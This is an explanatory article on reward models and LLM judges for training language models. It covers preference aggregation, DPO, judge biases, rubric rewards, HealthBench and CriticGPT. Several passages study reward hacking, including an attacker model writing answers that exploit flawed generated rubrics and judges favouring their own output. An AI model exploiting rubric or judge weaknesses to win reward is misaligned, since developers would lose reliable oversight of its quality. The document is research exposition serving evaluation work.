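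Most of these ambiguities do not matter for finding the best policy in a single environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance, because they show only which result is better, and choosing between a safe option and a gamble requires knowing how much better. Moving to a new environment is riskier because if the agent can reach situations it could not reach before, the rewards there depend mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate.

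### Letters that no one compared

For a letter-writing model, training itself can cause this kind of shift as the policy's outputs change. Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee covers only pairs that the data-gathering process would produce. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers a simple theoretical model of the rest, in which every answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and for any other answer the best estimate of quality is still the overall average.

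Real reward models extrapolate, and they usually have to. For each of 1,000 prompts, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers and split them into 300 pairs for comparison, using each answer only once. If each answer had its own independent score, one could raise both scores in a pair by the same amount without changing the loss, so the labels would not rank answers from different pairs. The reward model can rank them only because it computes all scores with the same weights, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. That makes learned judges useful, but it also means that an unusual letter gets a definite-looking score that no comparison has tested. Pukdee and colleagues find that the amount of data needed for training depends on two factors, the links between compared answers and the margin, meaning how lopsided the preferences are.

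The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, which also affect the policy's training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. Multiplying every score by ten does not help, because developers commonly normalise the scale. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy reward with more spread could even give better results than training on the ground-truth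 reward.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose letter A is the most complete, B the clearest and C the shortest, and that 60% of nurses prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Matching each preference requires a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. But the three gaps, $r_A-r_B$, $r_B-r_C$ and $r_C-r_A$, always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three letters the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

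The nurses' combined preferences can form a circle even when each nurse is consistent. If one ranks the letters A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also attributes such circles to different qualities deciding different comparisons.

The formula also restricts preferences that do not form a circle. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, the score gaps add to 1.6, and the formula requires A to beat C 83% of the time. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that the preferences among $n$ answers involve $n(n-1)/2$ separate probabilities, while the scores supply only $n-1$ free numbers. For ten letters, nine numbers have to describe 45 probabilities. Having so few free numbers is also the formula's main attraction, because fitting them takes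 fewer comparisons.

### Sixty per cent against forty

Circles may be rare in practice, but disagreement between labellers is not, and one score has to merge their views somehow. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three letters A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. Everyone prefers B to C. If the developer collects all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C:

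| Pair | Labellers who prefer the first letter | Probability under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the top score, and the reward model wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A. This happens because the slope of the loss is zero for every answer at the minimum, which requires each answer's predicted win rates to have the same total as its actual ones. For A, 0.42 + 0.78 equals 0.6 + 0.6. The fit therefore reproduces each answer's average win rate (0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C), but not its win rates in individual comparisons.

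Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate if data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often and the scores are unrestricted. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower.

B is a defensible winner because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% put A last. But the developer never chose this voting rule, under which the order of two letters can depend on which third letter is in the dataset. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. The rule also rewards tactical labelling. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win.

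Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to score that information low, although the minority who need it lose far more than the majority gain. Even unlimited data would not solve this problem. Suppose half of all people value letter B three points above A and the other half value it one point below, so that B is better by one point on average. If the first half instead value B one point above A and the other half three points below, B is worse by one point on average. The labels split evenly in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the labels cannot distinguish them.

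Random mistakes are much less of a problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the noise in people's judgments has the same distribution for every answer and meets a mild condition, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Problems arise when the hidden influence favours some answers over others, as income does in the grant example.

A developer also cannot tell from anonymous pairs which groups the labellers fall into. If half of them rank three letters A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and B is everyone's middle choice. The pairs split the same way if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then A is everyone's middle choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying such groups takes rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's labellers produced such rankings, but a developer who trains on the separate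 pairs without recording which ranking each came from loses this information.

### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a comparison that A won is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

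where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If labels about an answer conflict in a way that its text does not explain, training can widen that answer's distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels.

The researchers tested both versions on a mixture of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data with the opposite aim, so that the prompt did not indicate which aim applied. Then, for 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers), they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one.

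| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, judged by a low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, judged by a low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low score" is the level that an answer's score has only a 1% chance of falling below. The gain comes entirely from using this low score, since judging answers by their mean score did worse than an ordinary reward model. Using the low score also lowers accuracy on helpfulness by up to two points. The experiment trained no chatbot against these reward models, and the relabelling made the hidden conflict sharper than it was in the original data.

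A wide distribution shows that people disagree but not who is right, so caution could lower the score of an answer that a minority badly needs because it is controversial. The grant information might score even lower than before. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers also read the answers with the widest distributions to find out what people disagree about.

### Judges that read both answers

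Another option is to replace the single score with a pairwise preference model, which takes the prompt and both answers as input and predicts which answer people prefer. It can represent circular preferences, where most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It can also predict that 60% prefer A to B, whatever they think of C. A developer can then choose the voting rule openly. For example, the Copeland rule counts how many rivals each answer beats by a majority, so A wins the 60-to-40 example.

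*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of judging answers in pairs. Comparing 16 letters with one another means reading 120 pairs, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each letter once. The verdict also changes with the order in which the two answers appear, and shuffling the order during training reduces this effect without removing it. Training the policy is also more complicated, because a preference is always relative to some other answer. Researchers have to choose an opponent, such as a fixed older policy, or set up a game in which two policies compete.

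Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model reads each answer once and returns a short list of numbers. In the simplest case there are two, $(u,v)$, which place the answer at a point on a plane, and the preference for A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(u_A v_B - v_A u_B)$$

Swapping the letters flips the sign inside σ, so the two probabilities add to one and order no longer matters. If the three letters from the circular example are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time. A smaller circle could lower that to 60%. If $v$ is 1 for every answer, the expression reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(u_A-u_B)$.

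Comparing sixteen letters this way takes only 16 readings, plus a little arithmetic for each pair. On a test set of circular preferences that the researchers built, the method was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The method also scored consistently higher than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The first result shows that the method can represent circular preferences, but not how often real preferences are circular. A developer who adopts the method still has to pick an opponent or a voting rule, because no point on the plane is naturally the best.

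### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Their derivation starts from the usual goal, which is a high reward minus a charge of $\beta$ for every nat of divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

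Define a new policy that multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the goal rearranges to $-\beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Nobody can use this formula directly, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

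$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that a developer can compute from the two policies' probabilities alone:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{pref}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{pref}}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rej}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rej}}\mid x)}\right)$$

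Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred letter three times as probable as under the reference policy and the rejected letter half as probable. The implicit rewards are then 0.11 and −0.07, and the predicted chance of the nurse's choice is only 54%. To reach the 69% of the first example, training would have to raise the preferred letter's probability by a factor of about 3,000 relative to the rejected letter's.

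With DPO, the developer doesn't need a separate reward model or new answers generated during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as reinforcement learning against a reward model at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. But the logarithm of the probability ratio, times β, is still a reward model, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". They prove that it can express any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry formula, up to the constant for each prompt. DPO therefore shares that formula's limits, so it cannot represent circular preferences and merges disagreement in the same way. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that it is open to overoptimisation too.

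This loss also doesn't constrain answers outside the data. It depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall while both letters become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further. The lost probability then goes to letters that no nurse has compared.

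## Language models as judges: principles, rubrics and written reasoning

A reward model holds its standard in its weights, so a developer who wants a different standard has to collect new comparisons. With a general-purpose language model as the judge, the developer can write the standard in words and change it by editing a sentence. The judge can also give reasons for its verdicts. But it doesn't always interpret the written standard the same way.

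### Marks, comparisons and reference answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to prompt a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and returns the better one or a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a mark. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a reference answer, such as a physician's reply to the dizzy patient. Single-answer grading takes the least computation when there are many answers to grade, but Zheng and colleagues expected its marks to shift more than comparisons do when a developer changes the judge model.

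To compare the judges with people, the researchers wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-bench, and collected answers from six chatbots. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first part, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties, including every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. Agreement was nearly 100% when one chatbot was much better than the other, but 70% when they were closely matched, which is the more relevant case for training.

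Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-bench and two other benchmarks in March and April 2026. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side returns each verdict. Guessing gives a kappa of 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. A judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

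Much of that gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. With only two verdicts, each equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. With ties counted, Zheng and colleagues' 66% agreement works out to a kappa of about 0.49, and their 63% agreement between two people to about 0.45. So a kappa of 0.48 is about as much agreement as two people reach on these questions.

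This also explains why MT-bench barely separates good judges from mediocre ones. Across all 21 judges, raw agreement ranged from 78.8% to 85.1% on MT-bench and from 64.5% to 96.4% on JudgeBench, whose 350 items each have an objectively correct verdict.

### Principles in place of labellers

Anthropic had already used a language model to produce preference data in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The developer writes a short list of principles, the "constitution", and no person labels replies for harm. For the patient's letter, one principle might be to choose the reply less likely to make her ignore a warning sign. According to Anthropic's summary of the method, the model in training writes two replies to a prompt, and a language model decides which is better. A preference model learns from many such verdicts, and its score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic calls this reinforcement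 learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

One motive was speed, since a developer can change the objective without collecting new human labels. Anthropic also wanted to stop its assistant from being evasive, so it trained the assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests. A third motive was to make the principles behind the system's behaviour more transparent. The constitution achieves that only in part, because a language model interprets the principles, and the preference model that supplies the reward then generalises from those verdicts to new replies. Someone who reads the constitution learns what Anthropic asked for but can't work out how a particular reply will score.

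### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that gives its verdict immediately can misgrade answers to problems it is able to solve. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to elementary mathematics problems that it solved correctly when asked separately. They tested ten such questions, each judged in both orders, and GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6 of 20, though its working often repeated the mistake from the answer being graded. When it solved the problem in a separate step and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a judge reasons better before it has seen the answers.

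DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from 2025, bases its scores entirely on written reasoning. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes principles for judging answers to that particular question, critiques each answer against them, and gives each answer its own score. For the patient's letter, the principles might concern whether the advice about the tablet is safe and whether she will read to the end. Its developers used reinforcement learning to make the principles fit the question and the critiques more accurate.

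Because the model writes its reasoning afresh each time, two runs can produce different marks. DeepSeek-GRM uses this variation by sampling several evaluations in parallel and combining them in a vote, while a second model, called a meta reward model, guides the vote. Suppose four evaluations give letter A marks of 7, 8, 7 and 3, and letter B marks of 6, 6, 6 and 9. B wins 27 to 25. If the second model rates the fourth evaluation as poor, perhaps because it missed that B names no warning signs, and the vote leaves it out, A wins 22 to 18.

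Sampling several evaluations lets a developer improve accuracy by using more computing time when judging, without training a larger judge. As with human labels, this averages out errors that vary between evaluations but not errors they all share, and the second model may not understand the medicine any better.

### A rubric for the letter

DeepSeek-GRM writes its standard while it judges. With a rubric, the developer fixes the criteria for each prompt beforehand. Let $m_i$ be 1 if an answer does what criterion $i$ describes and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight. With $D$ for the desired criteria and $U$ for the undesired ones, the reward is the weight of desired criteria met plus the weight of undesired criteria avoided, divided by the total weight:

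$$r = \frac{\sum_{i\in D} w_i m_i + \sum_{i\in U} w_i (1-m_i)}{\sum_{i\in D\cup U} w_i}$$

Gunjal and colleagues use weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. They word pitfalls as things the answer avoids, which gives the same arithmetic. A rubric for the letter with one criterion of each kind could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
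|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to talk to the clinic before stopping the tablet | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Names symptoms that mean she should call today | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the tablet can make her dizzy when she stands | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Undesired: promises that the dizziness is harmless | 0.9 | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Reward | 2.9 in total | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

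Letter A wins because the false promise lowers B's score more than the missing symptoms lower A's. If the pitfall had a weight of 0.6, B would win by 0.77 to 0.73. The researchers chose the weights by hand, and a physician could reasonably prefer either set of weights.

A blank page would score 0.31 under this rubric because it contains no false promise. HealthBench instead deducts points when an answer does something undesirable, so a blank page scores zero. Scores under the two methods differ only by a constant and a change of scale, so training with the advantage formula in *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same result with either. However, a reader could mistake a score of 0.31 for a sign that a letter is a third of the way to being good.

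### What the rubric adds in training

Experts can't write a rubric for every training question, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models do it. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 scientific ones. The models worked from reference answers and gave each rubric 7 to 20 criteria. A policy with 7 billion parameters then wrote 16 answers to each question, and gpt-4o-mini graded them.

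The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program combines the marks with a formula. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential", and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall and produced the gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science test GPQA-Diamond. However, nobody can recompute its mark from the criteria, which removes part of a rubric's appeal.

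In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The experiment roughly separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
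| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer, with no rubric, achieved almost two-thirds of the total gain. The paper calls even its weakest rubric method significantly better than marking against a reference, but the difference in this table is 0.3 points. The 4.2-point gain between the second row and the last is more convincing. The reference answer was available in both cases, and the rubric made better use of it. Human-written rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers.

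In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment, rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was concise. In a separate test, they had judges of different sizes score an answer that a practitioner had approved and an edited version of it. The rubric helped every judge rank the pair correctly, especially the small ones. A small model may fail to identify which symptoms matter after a patient starts a new blood-pressure tablet, but it can check whether a letter mentions fainting if the rubric lists that symptom.

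Rubrics are useful even where a program can check the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps.

### How doctors built HealthBench

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 doctors from 60 countries, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Its 5,000 conversations came partly from synthetic generation and partly from people testing models adversarially, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten for each conversation. A criterion might require a particular fact or tell the model to avoid jargon, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains.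 GPT-4.1 checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is the share of possible points earned.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of doctors, and The Decoder reports that the model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. That supports using the model in place of one doctor to judge whether an answer meets a criterion. The comparison doesn't test whether the criteria cover what matters, and if doctors often disagreed with each other, the model's agreement with them could also be low.

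An overall score can also hide failures where they would do the most harm. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

### Answer order

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of answer order by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing a judge the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Both judges tended to favour the first answer. Even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart, so the test exaggerates the effect for ordinary pairs. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that small judges are still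 often inconsistent. Across 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases, Qwen 3 4B in 44% and Llama 3 8B in 76%.

Four studies from 2026 measured order bias in the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, and got very different results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge*, which used summaries, it gave 329 order-biased verdicts, and in 83% of them it chose whichever summary came second. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* found that it contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset when their order was swapped. Norman and colleagues found only a slight bias on MT-bench. The strength and direction of the bias seem to depend on more than the model, so a developer has to measure it on the task and prompt they will actually use.

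Norman and colleagues show the judge every pair of answers in both orders and measure how far the win share of the answer shown first departs from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge that often contradicted itself would still score zero if its errors favored the first and second positions equally, so a low score rules out an overall preference for one position but not inconsistency.

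Running the judge again with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias either. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but had the two largest biases of the 21 judges. Built-in reasoning doesn't remove the bias. Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 reached 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.094.

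To reduce the influence of answer order, Zheng and colleagues propose judging each pair twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments and turns inconsistent verdicts into ties. Answer order doesn't affect a judge that scores one answer at a time against a rubric.

### Padding and a judge's own writing

To test whether judges prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answers 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 8.7% of the time. In 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict (less than 0.011 for each judge).

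Judges have probably improved, but the two tests measure different things. Norman and colleagues studied answers whose lengths happened to differ, under a single set of instructions, and nobody had padded those answers to win. A policy in training produces many kinds of padding, and it can raise its score with any one that works.

Zheng and colleagues also suspected that judges favour their own writing. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but the researchers had too little data to rule out other explanations. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for this bias by turning the hidden tests for programming problems into rubric criteria, so that running the code showed objectively whether each criterion was met. They then measured how often a judge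 passed a criterion that the code had failed, and divided the rate for the judge's own code by the rate for code from unrelated models.

Most judges had a ratio above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so the ratio describes a small share of them. The ratio is also high partly because a model that is good at programming fails mainly on hard problems, where errors are difficult to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only problems of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and zero in the easiest.

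On HealthBench, researchers compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five judges from different developers and corrected for general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 about 4. The Llama models showed no clear preference for themselves. Because the comparison was with other models and not with doctors, it would miss any error that all five judges share.

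Judges favored their own answers less when using rubrics than when comparing two answers directly. With rubrics, the bias was stronger on criteria describing things an answer should avoid than on criteria describing things it should include. For the patient's letter, this means a judge is most likely to overlook false reassurance in its own writing. Pombal and colleagues expect this bias to speed up reward hacking in training but did not test this.

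### Rubrics for questions without an answer

If a model writes the rubric, its mistakes become part of the standard, and a careful judge will enforce them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One task asks for a single percentage, without hedging, for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence reports no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain results for hospital patients. An honest answer would explain that the evidence doesn't support any percentage.

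A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric for the task. It reasoned that no trials meant no chance of an effect, so it assigned 20 of the 100 points to answering 0.0%. The judge applied the rubric as written and gave 100 to an answer that said 0.0% and 36 to the honest answer.

Qin and colleagues measured how often this happens by having eleven models write rubrics from the question and the evidence alone. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote the highest-scoring answer it could, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded that answer and an honest one. Finally, Opus 5 checked the high-scoring answer against a certificate, which lists the claims the evidence permits and those it rules out. A rubric counts as exploited if an answer that violates the certificate scores at least as high as the honest one.

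On the 150 tasks in the main comparison, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks selected because at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed on them, the share ranged from 36% to 98%. When the researchers supplied rubrics based on the certificates, none of the 45 was exploited, so the same judge could grade these tasks properly with a good rubric.

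An instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence helped somewhat. On the 45 hard tasks, the share fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, though the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance. One good draft is also weak evidence that the next will be good. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks, some drafts were exploited and others were not.

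These rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the checker. The share judged to be exploited was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The range of 8% to 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how often generated rubrics fail, even on tasks built as traps, and most patients' questions are not traps. The attacker was also given the rubric, whereas a policy would have to find the same weakness through its rewards.

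### Reading and disputing a rubric

The error about ivermectin is in a single line, and a careful reader with the evidence could have found it before training began. In a reward model, the same error would appear only as a high score for a bad answer. A rubric also lets people disagree about specifics. A physician who prefers letter B to letter A can point to the pitfall's weight, and one who thinks the judge misread letter A can dispute the verdict on that criterion alone. With implicit aggregation, the physician can still read the criteria but can't tell how much each one affected the mark.

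The formula scores each criterion separately, even though a fault in one part of a letter can undo the good in another. Letter B lists the symptoms that should make the patient call today, but then promises her that the dizziness is harmless. If she believes that promise, she may not call, yet the letter still gets the full 0.7 for listing the symptoms.

The score depends only on the listed criteria. A six-page letter that met all three desired criteria and avoided the false promise would score 1.0, even though the patient might give up before she reached the warning signs.

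## Critics, ensembles and juries

A rubric judge can miss a fault that its criteria don't mention, and a tired human reviewer can miss faults too. Developers have tried to strengthen such judges by adding more models. A critic describes an answer's faults to help the person or model judging it. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one, and a jury, or panel, counts the votes of several language models. How much these methods help depends mostly on whether the added models notice faults that the first judge misses.

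### Training a critic on planted bugs

Critics are awkward to train because a person who can't see the bug in a program also can't tell whether a critique of it is right. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI got around this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by planting the bugs themselves. Their critic, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family.

Contractors inserted a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also had access to a critic model, and the researchers asked them to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Nobody strictly enforced this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

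The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code and noted whether each one caught the planted bug, raised trivial complaints or described a problem that didn't exist. As usual, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the critic was trained to raise the score that model gave its critiques. CriticGPT is therefore itself the product of a learned judge, though that judge's training labels rest partly on a known fact, the planted bug. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about its other features. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

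A developer could do the same with letters to patients by deleting the sentence about fainting from a good letter and rewarding the critic for noticing that it is missing.

### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

For comparison, contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on each critique and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. Some planted bugs were very hard to find. The team trained classifiers to recognise altered code, and critics caught about 54% of the bugs in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier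 was most confidently wrong.

Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who had written them preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary use, although that set included only bugs that a person had already spotted, not the ones people miss.

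CriticGPT's critiques also contained more invented problems and nitpicks than human critiques did, though fewer than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". In one published sample, at least one of CriticGPT's complaints about a short encryption program was false.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. The researchers used a search procedure to control this trade-off. It produces 28 candidate critiques of an answer and keeps the one with the highest value of

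$$\text{reward model's score} + b \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

Raising $b$ favours longer critiques. The team could choose any balance between caution and thoroughness, but didn't know which would yield the best preference data.

In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own, but were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Other contractors preferred them to unassisted critiques 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unassisted ones. The contractors helped mostly by removing false complaints, though they did so imperfectly. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post that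 accompanied the paper, acknowledges that people sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about an invented problem.

### From better critiques to better verdicts

A critic is useful to a judge only if the judge then reaches better verdicts, and on this the evidence is much thinner.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large number of answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of those reviews, the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a reviewer who has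 just read a complaint may mark more harshly. Even so, finding one seriously flawed answer in every four flagged is a good use of a reviewer's time.

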